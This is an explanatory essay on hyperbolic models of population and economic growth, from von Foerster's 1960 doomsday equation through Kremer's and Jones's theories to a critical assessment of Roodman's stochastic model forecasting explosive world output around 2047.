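World population growth has fallen by more than half since its 1960s peak of about 2% a year. At 0.9%, it still adds as many as 70 million people a year, according to Deseret News. The main change was in births. Shendruk puts the global birth rate at roughly half its 1960 level. The United Nations estimates that fertility fell from about five children per woman in the 1960s to 3.3 in 1990 and 2.3 in 2024. Nater (2026) reports in *Experts* that two-thirds of people now live in countries where fertility is below 2.1 children per woman, roughly the level needed to keep a population stable in the long run.

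Food did not run short in the way many people feared in 1960. Deseret News reports that the undernourished share of the world's population fell from an estimated 30–35% in 1970 to 10% in the last decade. Von Foerster and colleagues had expected technology to keep feeding a growing population, and on this they were more accurate than the pessimists they argued against.

Von Foerster and his colleagues wrongly assumed that better living conditions would keep producing faster population growth. They treated the growth rate as a rough indicator of living standards. This was reasonable for most of history, since extra food meant more surviving children. After the 1960s, living standards kept rising in much of the world while families became smaller. Cohen objects that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

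This criticism is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, whose last page is about reducing births. The authors proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. It would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to an average of just over two children per family. They listed measures that had already been suggested, including legislation and heavy taxes on larger families, but did not say how much compulsion they would accept.

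The birth rate did fall by about half, though no worldwide mechanism controlled it. Some governments used compulsion, most famously China with its one-child policy, but fertility also fell in many countries that did not. Population has kept growing because death rates fell too and because earlier high birth rates left many young people who later had children.

Within weeks, one reader identified the mechanism missing from the equation, and her account of why women were having so many children was a better guide to the next sixty years than the equation was. MacEachern found her letter to von Foerster, dated November 1960. She was a housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, pregnant again in middle age. She wrote that overpopulation would soon come under control if women could have only the children they wanted, but that they lacked safe birth control and any legal alternative to an unwanted pregnancy.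 Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly.

### Did the authors mean it?

Some of von Foerster's defenders think that judging the forecast by its outcome misunderstands the paper. The complex-systems researcher Luis Rocha wrote *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) in response to Javier Birchenall's "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark" (*Science*, 2026). Rocha says Birchenall credits von Foerster's paper with an innovative model and some successful predictions before describing its eventual failure, but overlooks the paper's humour.

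Rocha argues that von Foerster never expected doomsday in 2026 and mainly wanted to show that extrapolation fails in complex systems because they adapt and regulate themselves. Rocha discussed the paper with von Foerster, who said he wanted to show that a stationary model was hopeless and to persuade people to limit population growth before finite resources limited it.

Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) supports part of this. It reported that von Foerster did not really believe in infinite population and was using the equation to draw attention to a real problem. MacEachern notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician, and that an early draft had humanity "choke" to death in 2026 before the authors chose the funnier "squeezed to death". MacEachern also thinks the surviving papers do not fully reveal von Foerster's intentions.

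The claim that the authors meant to show that extrapolation fails is harder to reconcile with what they published. They presented the historical fit as support for their theory, gave the date a margin of error, and defended the work in print for two years. Their argument for birth control also assumes that the trend would continue if nobody acted. It seems more likely that von Foerster thought an infinite population was absurd but the acceleration was real. If so, the fair test is whether growth would keep rising without a deliberate programme to stop it, and it stopped rising within a few years of publication.

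### What thirty good years could show

The curve's early success was weaker evidence than it looked, because other curves would have done as well or better over the same period. Constant growth of 1.9% a year from the actual 1960 population comes within 2% of the United Nations figures for both 1975 and 1990, whereas the hyperbola was about 12% too low in 1975 and 6% too low in 1990. Three decades of data could therefore hardly distinguish growth that was accelerating towards infinity from growth at a constant percentage rate. The 1.9% rate is chosen with hindsight, so the comparison doesn't show that an exponential forecast made in 1960 would have been more accurate.

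The hyperbola's distinctive predictions were all for years after 1990. The curve rose by a factor of only 1.8 between 1960 and 1990, but by 2020 it had reached 26.6 billion, compared with 9.4 billion for constant growth. The actual population in 2020 was 7.9 billion, so the constant-growth forecast was too high by about a fifth and the hyperbola by more than a factor of three.

The published margin of ±5.5 years did not allow for the chance that population would stop following a hyperbola. The authors calculated it by assuming that growth was hyperbolic, so it reflects only how precisely 24 scattered estimates locate the end of the curve. More data from before 1960 would not have corrected this omission. Even at the late end of the margin, with the singularity moved to 2032 and the other parameters unchanged, the formula gives almost 15 billion people for 2020.

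## Is there a reason why growth should speed up as the economy grows?

A forecaster needs a theory of why growth accelerated, because the trend will last only as long as its cause does. Von Foerster and colleagues gave a vague explanation about communication and coalitions. Economists have since developed a more exact one, in which a larger population has more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output supports a still larger population.

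### Why ideas are different

*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) compares a computer with a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but a programmer has to write the program only once. Economists call ideas "nonrival" because one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else.

Because a design can be reused without being invented again, production has increasing returns, which means that doubling every input more than doubles output. A company can double a factory's output just by building an identical factory on identical land, with the same machines and the same number of workers. If the design improves too, output more than doubles.

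More people means more inventors. If one person in a million comes up with a better plough, a population of 10 million will have ten such inventors, and everyone can use the best of their designs.

The argument applies to people who share ideas, however slowly, and not to each country separately. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, points out that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but was richer, because it could use technology from all over the world. Ideas can take centuries to spread. Grinin, Markov and Korotayev (2014), in *Mathematical Modeling of Biological and Social Evolutionary Macrotrends*, describe how the Hittites guarded a monopoly on ironworking in the second millennium BCE. Ploughing improved greatly once ironworking spread.

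### Kremer's derivation

Kremer turned this feedback into a growth equation. Output, Y, depends on technology, A, and population, P, with a fixed amount of land:

Y = A·P^α

Because land is fixed, each extra worker adds less output than the one before, so α is less than 1. Dividing output by P gives income per person, A/P^(1−α), which rises with technology and falls with population.

Next comes Thomas Malthus's assumption that population growth always brings income back to a subsistence level, m. Setting A/P^(1−α) equal to m and solving for population gives

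P = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

If α is 2/3, the exponent is 3, so doubling the level of technology eventually supports eight times as many people at the same income. Population therefore grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, or three times as fast in this example.

Kremer then assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population, and that each invention improves technology by a fixed percentage. The growth rate of technology is then gP, where g is research productivity per person. Combining this with the previous step gives

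growth rate of population = (g/(1−α))·P

This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1, but Kremer derived it from assumptions that can be tested separately.

The Malthusian assumption is well supported for the period before 1800. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) cites estimates that real wages in England were about the same in 1800 as in 1300, and that wages in China were lower in the late eighteenth century than in the early first century.

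In a fuller version of Kremer's model, population never reaches infinity because there is a limit to how fast people can multiply. As technology accelerates, population growth can't keep up, and income rises above subsistence. At high enough incomes, people have fewer children, and population growth declines. The slowdown in population growth since the 1960s is therefore consistent with Kremer's theory, although it departed from von Foerster's curve.

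### Growth and population over a million years

Kremer's first test used the population series described earlier, from 1 million BCE to 1990. For each of 37 intervals, he compared the population's growth rate with its size at the start. If the pace of technological improvement didn't depend on population, the two should be unrelated.

Kremer found a strong effect. When he let the data choose the exponent, he estimated B at 1.03 (standard error 0.08). Leaving out the last two intervals, which the demographic transition may have affected, raised the estimate to 1.22 (standard error 0.11). Both estimates give more weight to longer intervals, over which random fluctuations tend to average out. Without the weights, the estimates were 1.43 for the full sample and 0.91 for the shorter one. Kremer advised taking these estimates "with a grain of salt".

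The regression is good evidence against constant growth over the whole of history, but it can't distinguish a smooth acceleration from a single jump. If population had grown by 0.05% a year until 1800 and by 1% a year ever since, every interval with fast growth would also have a large population. The regression would then find a positive relationship even though population size had no effect on growth within either period.

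Kremer replied that growth sped up before the Industrial Revolution. In his figures, it was about twice as fast between 1 and 1600 CE as in the previous ten thousand years, but this comparison depends on the unreliable estimate for 1 CE. When he ended the data in 1960, he also found a break in the relationship at 1800, as a jump would produce.

The fit is also much worse for ancient times than the overall fit statistics suggest. Between 5000 and 4000 BCE, population in Kremer's series grew by 0.034% a year. His weighted straight-line fit gives about 0.003%, less than a tenth as much. This error barely affects the regression because 0.03 percentage points is tiny next to modern growth rates of nearly 2%. Kremer suggests that the settlement of new land, which his model leaves out, may have added to early growth.

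He also considered whether errors in the data could have created the result. Random errors would work against his model, because an estimate that is too low makes a population look smaller and its growth over the next interval look faster. He thought that McEvedy and Jones, who supplied most of the numbers, had pictured population jumping after major inventions and then levelling off, which would not favour his model either. Deliberate curve-fitting is therefore an unlikely explanation, though their guesses may still be inaccurate.

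Roodman also objects that Kremer's method adds a separate random error to each interval. If growth depends on population, a decade of unusually fast growth leaves more people, which speeds up growth in the next decade. Roodman simulated 10,000 histories with this feedback to see how much the flaw matters. Kremer's method got B nearly right on average, but its estimates were almost three times as spread out as those from Roodman's method.

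### Regions cut off by rising seas

Kremer's second test relies much less on the world population series. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the sea level and flooded the land bridges between several regions. People in different regions then had little or no contact with each other until about 1500 CE. If the regions started with similar technology and population densities, the largest would have had the most inventors and should have advanced furthest.

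| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |

The ranking by technology matches the ranking by area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, but Kremer places them behind the Old World. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked several mainland tools, including the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which is near Tasmania and much smaller, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

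Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so Kremer put the probability of this match at 1 in 24 if population had no effect on technology. Including Flinders Island lowers it to 1 in 120. These probabilities hold only if every ranking would otherwise be equally likely, which is doubtful. A larger landmass also has more plants and animals to domesticate and a wider range of climates, so farming might start earlier there even if the number of inventors made no difference. Five cases are too few to separate these explanations.

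Small populations can also fall behind by losing technologies. Archaeological evidence shows that Tasmanians once made bone tools and later lost the skill. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* attributes such losses to chance and incomplete teaching, which do more damage where few people know a technique. This supports the idea that population size affects technology, but through a process that Kremer's basic equation leaves out.

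The test gives much weaker support for the exact equation. To produce the Old World's density in 1500 from his estimate for 10,000 BCE, Kremer needed population growth to rise by 3.35 percentage points for every extra billion people. The figure from his regressions is about 0.5. Even with the higher value, the model predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimate in the table. A larger starting population would reduce the gap with the regressions, and Kremer notes that some estimates for 10,000 BCE are as high as 10 million. The isolated regions are therefore modest evidence that more people produce more technology, but very little evidence that B equals 1.

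### Does the feedback have to lead to infinity?

Kremer built on Ronald Lee's 1988 model, in which growth can accelerate forever without a singularity. Lee's model has the same two-way relationship between population and technology as Kremer's. But in a simplified one-variable version, each doubling of population adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of doubling it. After ten doublings, roughly the increase from 10,000 BCE to the 1970s, Lee's growth rate has risen by ten equal steps, while Kremer's has multiplied by 1,024.

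The verbal argument that more people have more ideas gives a reason to expect acceleration, but it doesn't favour either equation. Whether the curve reaches infinity depends on a mathematical choice that neither author could check directly.

Kremer's assumption that each invention improves technology by a fixed percentage is also open to question. The economist Charles Jones argues that as knowledge grows, further improvements may take more work, perhaps because people make the easy discoveries first. A simple version of his equation for producing ideas is

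growth rate of technology = g·P/A^β

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, this is Kremer's equation. With β above 0, a constant number of researchers produces slower and slower growth.

The consequences depend on what determines population. Suppose first that population grows at a fixed rate, n, regardless of output. Technology then settles at a steady growth rate of n/β, because the growing number of researchers exactly offsets the growing difficulty of advancing technology. This is why Jones concludes that long-run growth in income per person is proportional to population growth. If population stops growing, income growth eventually fades.

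Now suppose instead that population responds to output, as Malthus thought. In Kremer's model, A is proportional to P^(1−α), so the equation above makes growth proportional to P^(1−β(1−α)). The scale exponent is therefore

B = 1 − β(1−α)

The quantity 1−α is land's share of output. Kremer considers one third a generous estimate, and uses 0.1 as an example in a version of the model that includes capital.

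| β | B if land's share is 1/3 | B if land's share is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.7 |

Growth can thus be hyperbolic even if ideas get harder to find, provided that extra output keeps producing extra people. But the conditions for hyperbolic growth may be only narrowly met. Jones reports a β of about 3 for the United States since the 1930s, which gives exponential growth if land's share is a third. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* similarly reports that hyperbolic growth could disappear when a key parameter of Kremer's model was re-estimated with recent data.

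Kremer's own calculation implies a β of only 0.6, but he got it partly by assuming that population growth had been proportional to population throughout history, so it can't support that assumption. On the other hand, a figure for modern research laboratories may not apply well to farmers improving their seeds and tools. After some reading on the history of agriculture, Garfinkel also doubts that innovation drove premodern growth as much as Kremer's model requires. If he is right, the value of β matters less, because much of the early growth had other causes.

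### Why steady growth is hard to explain

Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years. This steadiness is often the main reason for doubting that growth will accelerate again, but it is surprisingly hard to derive from economic theory.

Suppose that output equals capital, K, raised to a power a, and that people reinvest a fixed share, s, of output. Ignoring wear and tear, capital then grows at the rate s·K^(a−1), which is the hyperbolic equation with B = a − 1. Growth slows down if a is below 1, speeds up without limit if a is above 1, and is steady only if a is exactly 1.

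Roodman extends this reasoning to an economy where output feeds back into technology, capital, population and human capital (people's skills and education). The factory argument implies roughly constant returns to the physical and human inputs together, so improving technology as well gives increasing returns overall. Roodman finds that steady, positive growth essentially never occurs in such a system. Inputs either dwindle as they wear out or grow explosively.

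Roodman illustrates this with two simulations. Population starts at 1 in both, while the other three inputs start at 0.03117 in one and 0.03107 in the other. In the run with the lower value, wear and tear exceeds reinvestment and the economy falls into a poverty trap. In the other, output barely changes for a very long time and then explodes. Roodman chose the starting value so that this would happen around 1800. Output can explode even if ideas become harder to find. In his example, the difficulty would have to rise much faster than recent US data suggest before the system could stabilize.

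Standard growth models avoid this problem by assuming that some inputs do not respond to output. The best-known one, by Robert Solow and Trevor Swan, assumes that labour and technology grow at constant rates, so output growth eventually settles at a constant rate too.

Jones argues that population naturally grows in proportion to its size, because cells divide and people have children, which makes it a plausible source of exponential growth. Roodman replies that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person stayed about the same. Jones himself attributes only about 20% of US growth since 1950 to population growth, and most of the rest to more education, more research and better use of talent. These changes can't continue indefinitely, since there are limits to how long people can spend in school and what share of the workforce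 can do research. Recent growth may therefore have been steady partly by coincidence.

Roodman's result depends just as heavily on the assumption that every input responds to output. Population no longer responds as Malthus described, because richer families tend to have fewer children. Roodman allows for this by assuming that technology reduces investment in the number of children and increases investment in their education. In his example, the increase in human capital fully offsets the slower population growth.

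Jones doubts that education can sustain this feedback forever. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive, 20 years of schooling produce a better researcher, but the next generation gets no further gain from the same 20 years. For skills to keep growing exponentially, children whose parents know twice as much would have to learn twice as much per hour, and Jones finds essentially no evidence of that. If he is right, the feedback weakens once families stop growing, unless something other than people can invent.

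### Acceleration as a single transition

In their unified growth theory, Galor and Weil try to explain slow premodern growth, the Industrial Revolution and the later fall in birth rates with one model. The model centers on parents' choice between having more children and educating the ones they have.

When technology hardly changes, children can learn what they need by watching their parents, and schooling has little value. Rapid change makes the parents' experience outdated and rewards people who can work out how to use new methods. Educated people in turn improve technology faster.

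At first, the population is small and technology improves too slowly for schooling to be worthwhile. Better technology mostly leads to more people, as in Kremer's model, and the larger population gradually speeds up progress. Past a certain population size, progress is fast enough for parents to start educating their children. Education and technology then reinforce each other, and the economy leaves its Malthusian state. Population growth rises for a while because families can afford more children, then falls as parents choose to have fewer children and educate them more.

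The timing in Galor and Weil's model roughly fits the history of England and Wales. Average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 9.1 years for those born around 1900, and fertility peaked in 1871. Galor and Weil designed the model with this history in mind, so the match isn't an independent test. They also caution that the model doesn't fully apply to countries developing today, which can import existing technology and medicine.

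On this account, much of the acceleration came from a one-time change from a population with almost no schooling to an educated one. Extrapolating from that change would be like predicting a teenager's adult height from a growth spurt. But the theory is consistent with the feedback between people and ideas, since population growth sets off the transition. Kremer objected to models that treat the whole period before industrialization as stagnant, despite inventions such as the wheel, the plough and the compass. Galor and Weil's model is less open to this criticism because it has technology improving throughout that period, though slowly.

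Steady growth after the transition also rests on Galor and Weil's assumption that technological progress depends on education and population size but not on how advanced technology already is. An educated population of constant size therefore produces constant growth. If ideas get harder to find, as Jones argues, the same population would produce slower and slower growth. Even without that complication, progress in their model keeps accelerating if population grows after the transition and slows down if it shrinks, and Galor and Weil make no firm prediction about population in that period.

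## How does a statistical model turn 12,000 years of output into an explosion date?

Theory can explain why growth might accelerate, but predicting a date requires estimating how strongly growth has depended on the economy's size and projecting that relationship forward. David Roodman made the most careful attempt for gross world product (GWP) in a paper he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He dated the paper June 2020 and posted it on a public preprint server in May 2026. Its data end in 2019, and its central estimate is that GWP becomes infinite in 2047.

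### What earlier fits left out

Most earlier authors first solved the growth equation to get a smooth curve on which size depends only on the date, then adjusted the curve until it passed close to the data. Korotayev and Malkov's curve for world output, for example, reaches infinity in July 2005. Roodman suspects that von Foerster and colleagues chose their end date somewhat informally and then fitted the rest of the equation around it. Later papers of this kind do not describe their methods precisely and apparently give no standard errors, which measure how much an estimate would typically vary through chance.

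A fit to a fixed curve also treats every gap between the data and the curve as random, with no effect on later output. If a plague cuts output in 1350, the method predicts that output will be back on the curve by the next date in the series. But if growth depends on the size of the economy, the plague also slows later growth. Suppose it cuts output by a third when the economy is 1,000 years from its singularity date and B is 0.55. The smaller economy grows at only 80% of its earlier rate, so the singularity is now 1,250 years away. An early invention brings the singularity closer. Two economies that start out identical and obey the same equation can therefore explode thousands of years apart.

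Kremer came closer to allowing for this, because he predicted growth over each interval from the population at its start. But he used a single random error for each interval, which leaves out how early shocks affect later growth within it. Applying a rule for five-year steps twice should give the rule for ten-year steps, but with Kremer's method it doesn't.

### An equation with shocks at every moment

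Roodman's model has shocks arriving continuously. Over a tiny step of time, dt, GWP changes by

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

where Y is GWP. The term s·Y^(1+B) is ordinary hyperbolic growth. The term δ·Y adds a constant percentage gain or loss. It is usually a loss and stands for depreciation, such as tools wearing out and skills dying with their owners. The last term is the random one. At every instant dW takes a new value, as likely to be positive as negative, and σ sets the typical size of the shock. Mathematicians call such an equation a diffusion.

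Each shock changes Y, and Y determines growth from then on, so the effects of good and bad luck carry forward. The equation also handles gaps of any length between data points consistently, which matters because the first two figures in Roodman's GWP series are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine.

To make the equation solvable, Roodman works with X = Y^(−B). Without shocks or depreciation, X falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity date. Shocks and depreciation make its path irregular, and GWP becomes infinite when X first reaches zero. The mathematician William Feller solved the equation for X in 1951, and finance theorists have used it heavily since. His solution gives the exact probability distribution of later values of X from any starting value.

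Roodman chose the form of the random term because it makes the equation solvable, but as a result B controls both how fast the economy grows and how much it fluctuates. The variance of the percentage shocks rises in proportion to the growth rate, so in the model a faster-growing economy must also be more erratic. Roodman warns that this restriction may distort the estimate of how random history has been.

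The equation also has only one variable, so it does not represent population, capital and technology separately. Roodman defends this by showing that when every input responds to output, all the growing inputs explode at the same time, and near that time each approximately follows a one-variable equation. The argument applies less well to the long Malthusian period, when population and income were adjusting to each other. Roodman accepts that his model may not reproduce both the long period of almost no growth and the recent take-off.

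### Finding the most likely parameters

The model has four unknown parameters: s, B, δ and σ. Roodman estimates them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the recorded history most probable. His series puts GWP at $274 billion in 1500 and $350 billion in 1600. For any trial set of parameters, Feller's solution gives the probability density of going from the first figure to the second in 100 years. A computer repeats this calculation for every pair of consecutive figures, multiplies the results, and adjusts the parameters until the product is as large as possible. Older, less certain figures get less weight.

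Roodman compared this method with Kremer's on simulated histories, and this method's average error in B was less than 0.001. He generated those histories with the same model, so the test shows only that the method works if the model is correct.

He fitted the model to four versions of the real series. They begin in either 1 million BCE or 10,000 BCE, and after 1950 they use either every year or every tenth year plus 2019. He mildly prefers the version that begins in 10,000 BCE and uses every tenth year, which has 36 figures and 35 steps between them. Starting in 10,000 BCE avoids the evolution of language 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, which probably changed how innovations spread. Using every tenth year reduces the influence of short-term fluctuations. If output tends to fall back to its trend after a good year, yearly data will make growth appear to slow as the economy gets larger, which lowers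 the estimate of B.

### The preferred estimate

Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. He also fitted a version with s set to zero, in which the average percentage growth rate is constant throughout history. This version fits the data so much worse that a standard statistical test rejects it (p < 0.001). Like Kremer's regressions, this result is strong evidence against one constant growth rate but not against a few separate jumps, because Roodman did not fit a model with jumps.

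In Roodman's theoretical model with several inputs, and under some simplifying assumptions, a B of 0.55 means that a dollar of research adds about as much to technology in an advanced economy as in a primitive one. But when Roodman applied a method adapted from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues to United States data from 1930 to 2015, he found that each doubling of technology cut the yield of a research dollar to about an eighth. Putting this result into his formula gives a B of about 0.15. Growth would still be hyperbolic, but an economy growing at 3.5% a year would take almost 190 years to reach infinite output.

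When the model starts from the actual GWP of $73.6 trillion in 2019, GWP reaches infinity by 2047 in half of its possible futures. This median date has a standard error of 8 years. As a rough check without the random term, the estimates of s and B imply growth of 7.1% a year for an economy of that size. The time left is 1 divided by the product of B and the growth rate, or about 25 years, which gives a date in the mid-2040s.

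Since output can't be infinite, Tom Davidson used his colleague Roodman's model to calculate instead when growth would first exceed 30% a year, a rate at which output doubles in under three years. The median date in his report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), is 2043.

The model puts the probability that GWP never explodes at about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make an explosion possible rather than inevitable. The probability is so small because the economy would avoid an explosion only if bad luck first shrank it to near the size at which growth and depreciation cancel out. Roodman estimates that size, very imprecisely, at $69 million a year, about a millionth of output in 2019 and enough to keep some 170,000 people at subsistence. The model builds up all bad luck from small, continuous shocks, so it cannot represent a sudden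 catastrophe such as a nuclear war, and the probability is no guide to the real chance that growth will stop.

Roodman also ran the fitted model forward from 10,000 BCE. The median explosion date in these simulated histories is 1527, but the dates vary widely. In a sample of twenty, one explodes by 3000 BCE and several have not exploded by 5000 CE. Roodman reports that actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 such histories, and he considers the model the best statistical description of world economic history he has seen. This comparison is a lenient test, though, because the simulated histories are so spread out and because he fitted the model to the same GWP figures.

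Simulations that start in 1 million BCE look much less like real history. With yearly data after 1950, the model gives humanity a 98% chance of never taking off. In a set of 99 simulated histories, 98 never escaped decline. Roodman suggests that humanity may have been very lucky, and that only the lucky histories produce people who can study them. He also suggests that the model may be badly incomplete over such a long period, since it uses the same parameters before and after language evolved. The second explanation is more plausible because the model leaves out the Malthusian adjustment that kept population and income in balance.

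### How the date changes with the data

The table shows the results for all four versions of the GWP series. The last column gives the growth rate each set of estimates implies for an economy the size of the world's in 2019. Actual growth was 2.9% that year and averaged 3.6% a year from 2010.

| Start of data | Data after 1950 | B | Median explosion year | Standard error | Implied growth in 2019 |
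|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | every tenth year (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 years | 7.1% |
| 10,000 BCE | every year | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 years | 4.4% |
| 1 million BCE | every tenth year | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 years | 8.5% |
| 1 million BCE | every year | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 years | 4.9% |

How often the data are sampled after 1950 affects the forecast more than whether they include the 990,000 years before 10,000 BCE. Using every year after 1950 instead of every tenth year delays the preferred explosion date by 26 years, while adding the oldest data brings it forward by 6. All four versions imply faster growth in 2019 than the world had, and those with the earliest explosion dates overstate it most.

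Roodman then varied the preferred version:

| Change | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| Lower early GWP figures | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Higher early GWP figures | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Data end in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Data end in 2000, De Long's series | 0.52 | 2022 |

For the first two rows, Roodman divided or multiplied every GWP figure by a factor based on HYDE's uncertainty band for that date. The factor is about 2.7 in 10,000 BCE, 2.1 in 1 CE and 1.3 in 1700. These changes move the explosion date by only three or four years, so the forecast doesn't depend much on whether the ancient figures are all too high or all too low. But Roodman moved all the figures in the same direction and did not test an error in a single one, such as the population estimate for 1 CE, which can determine whether growth appears to speed up before 1500.

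The last two rows are more troubling for the forecast. The explosion was 31 years away with data to 2000 and 28 years away with data to 2019, so the forecast date moved 16 years later in 19 years. De Long's series gives a median date of 2022, which has already passed. One missed median doesn't refute a model that puts half of its explosions after the median, but a later forecast date is what one would expect if growth had stopped following the curve.

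Roodman also applied the model to population and to output per person, although he thinks it suits them less well. In the model, a quantity is reinvested in itself, which isn't true of income per person.

| Series | B | Median explosion year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 0.56 | 2175 | 48 years |
| GWP per person | 1.70 | 2028 | 5 years |
| GDP per person in France | 0.95 | 2065 | 43 years |

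The exponent for population is almost the same as for GWP, but the explosion comes 128 years later because the fit includes the slowdown in population growth since the 1960s. The fit implies growth of 1.2% in 2019, close to the actual 1.1%, and growth that slow puts the explosion far in the future. Yakovenko (2025) fits a hyperbola with B = 1 to the period of fast population growth that began around 1700 and gets a singularity date of 2030. This is 145 years earlier than the date from the first fit, although both datasets run from 10,000 BCE to about the present.

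Roodman included France as a stand-in for the most advanced economies, because it has unusually good early records and was fairly rich in both Roman and modern times. The model fits both series of output per person poorly. When he starts the model from the figures for 10,000 BCE, the median simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE. This is a serious weakness, because any further acceleration now depends mainly on output per person.

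### Where the fit breaks down

For each figure in the series, the fitted model gives a range of predictions based on the previous figure. If the model is right, the actual figures should be spread evenly across the percentiles of these ranges, with about a tenth above the 90th percentile and a tenth below the 10th. Where one figure falls in its range also shouldn't help predict where the next falls in its own.

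Both versions with yearly data fail the tests for even spread and independence. The preferred version passes the test for even spread (p = 0.49), though Roodman cautions that this may be only because 35 steps are too few to reveal a problem. It fails the test for independence (p = 0.007). The figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 land progressively higher in their predicted ranges, and from 1960 onwards each figure lands lower in its range than the one before.

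The drift since 1960 is easy to reproduce from Roodman's estimates and his GWP series:

| Decade | Growth implied by the size of GWP at the start | Actual average growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 1960–70 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1970–80 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980–90 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2000–10 | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 2010–19 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

In the 1950s, the world economy grew almost three times as fast as the estimates imply. By the 2010s, it was growing at little more than half the implied rate. The implied rate rises every decade because GWP does, whereas actual growth has fallen since the 1960s. The early underestimate and the later overestimate partly cancel, which helps the model look better over the whole series than in any one period.

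Such large misses are compatible with the model only because its random fluctuations are enormous. The preferred estimates imply that, at the 2019 level of GWP, annual growth would typically differ from its expected rate by about 10 percentage points. In Roodman's series, annual growth stayed between −1% and 8% from 1951 to 2019. Recent growth has been both slower and much steadier than the model predicts.

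Because the later figures helped to set the parameters, Roodman ran a stricter test, closer to an out-of-sample one. For each of 14 dates from 1600 to 2019, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated 10,000 paths to that date, and checked where the actual figure fell among them. He left out dates before 1600 because the early data are too sparse for this test.

To predict output in 1820, Roodman used data up to 1700. Growth had averaged just under 0.2% a year over the previous two centuries, and between 1700 and 1820 it averaged 0.5%. He reports that GWP in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. Under the model, output that high had about a 1 in 20 chance, or 1 in 10 if equally extreme low figures are counted. One such result would be unremarkable, but the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though those predictions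 took the earlier speed-up into account. If the model were right, the chance of three consecutive figures all being in the top tenth would be 1 in 1,000. The last four figures, from 1990 to 2019, were all low compared with the simulated paths.

Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest. His test therefore indicates that, at least by this model's standards, the industrial revolution was more than the small fluctuation it appears to be on his graph. This supports the view that growth comes in jumps.

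Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* shows how much the model's recent errors affect its forecast. The model's median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7%, because it predicts growth from the size of the economy and doesn't directly account for the current growth rate. Davidson forced the model to start from more realistic rates. Starting from 3.5%, the average for world output over the previous 20 years, moves the first year of 30% growth from 2043 to about 2075. Starting from 2%, the recent rate in the richest economies, moves it to about 2110 or later.

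The delay is so long because hyperbolic growth is slowest in its early stages. With B at 0.55, growth takes about 65 years to rise from 2% to 7% but only about 20 more to reach 30%. The model starts at 7%, so it leaves out those 65 years. Davidson gives his adjusted versions more weight than the original, but he does not claim that they are better models, since recent growth may have been unusually slow.

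### What the standard error covers

The median explosion date has a standard error of 8 years, which gives a 95% range of about 2031 to 2063. This range reflects how precisely 35 noisy steps determine the model's four parameters. The date of the explosion itself is much less certain, just as a survey can establish a population's average height to within a centimetre although individual heights vary far more.

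The standard error of the median leaves out the randomness that would remain in future growth even if the parameters were known exactly. Davidson's forecast for the first year of 30% growth includes it. The 80% range runs from 2034, 9 years before the median, to 2065, 22 years after it, so random shocks can delay the explosion by more than they can bring it forward.

Both ranges assume that the equation is correct. Roodman says in a footnote that his simulated bands include random shocks and imprecise parameters, but not uncertainty about the model's structure. They therefore do not account for the possibility that growth came in jumps, or that the feedback from output to growth has weakened since the 1960s. The failed test for independence is evidence that the structure is wrong in some way. When errors persist from one date to the next, 35 steps also contain less information than 35 independent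 ones, so the calculated standard error will tend to be too small.

The 8 years also leave out uncertainty from the choice of data. Using yearly figures after 1950 moves the date by more than three standard errors, and stopping in 2000 moves it by two. The published margin for the 1960 population forecast had much the same limitation.

### Infinity as a sign of instability

Roodman does not believe that GWP will ever become infinite. He takes the projection of infinite GWP in 2047 as a sign that the equation has been applied outside the conditions in which it works, and he discusses what the equation leaves out.

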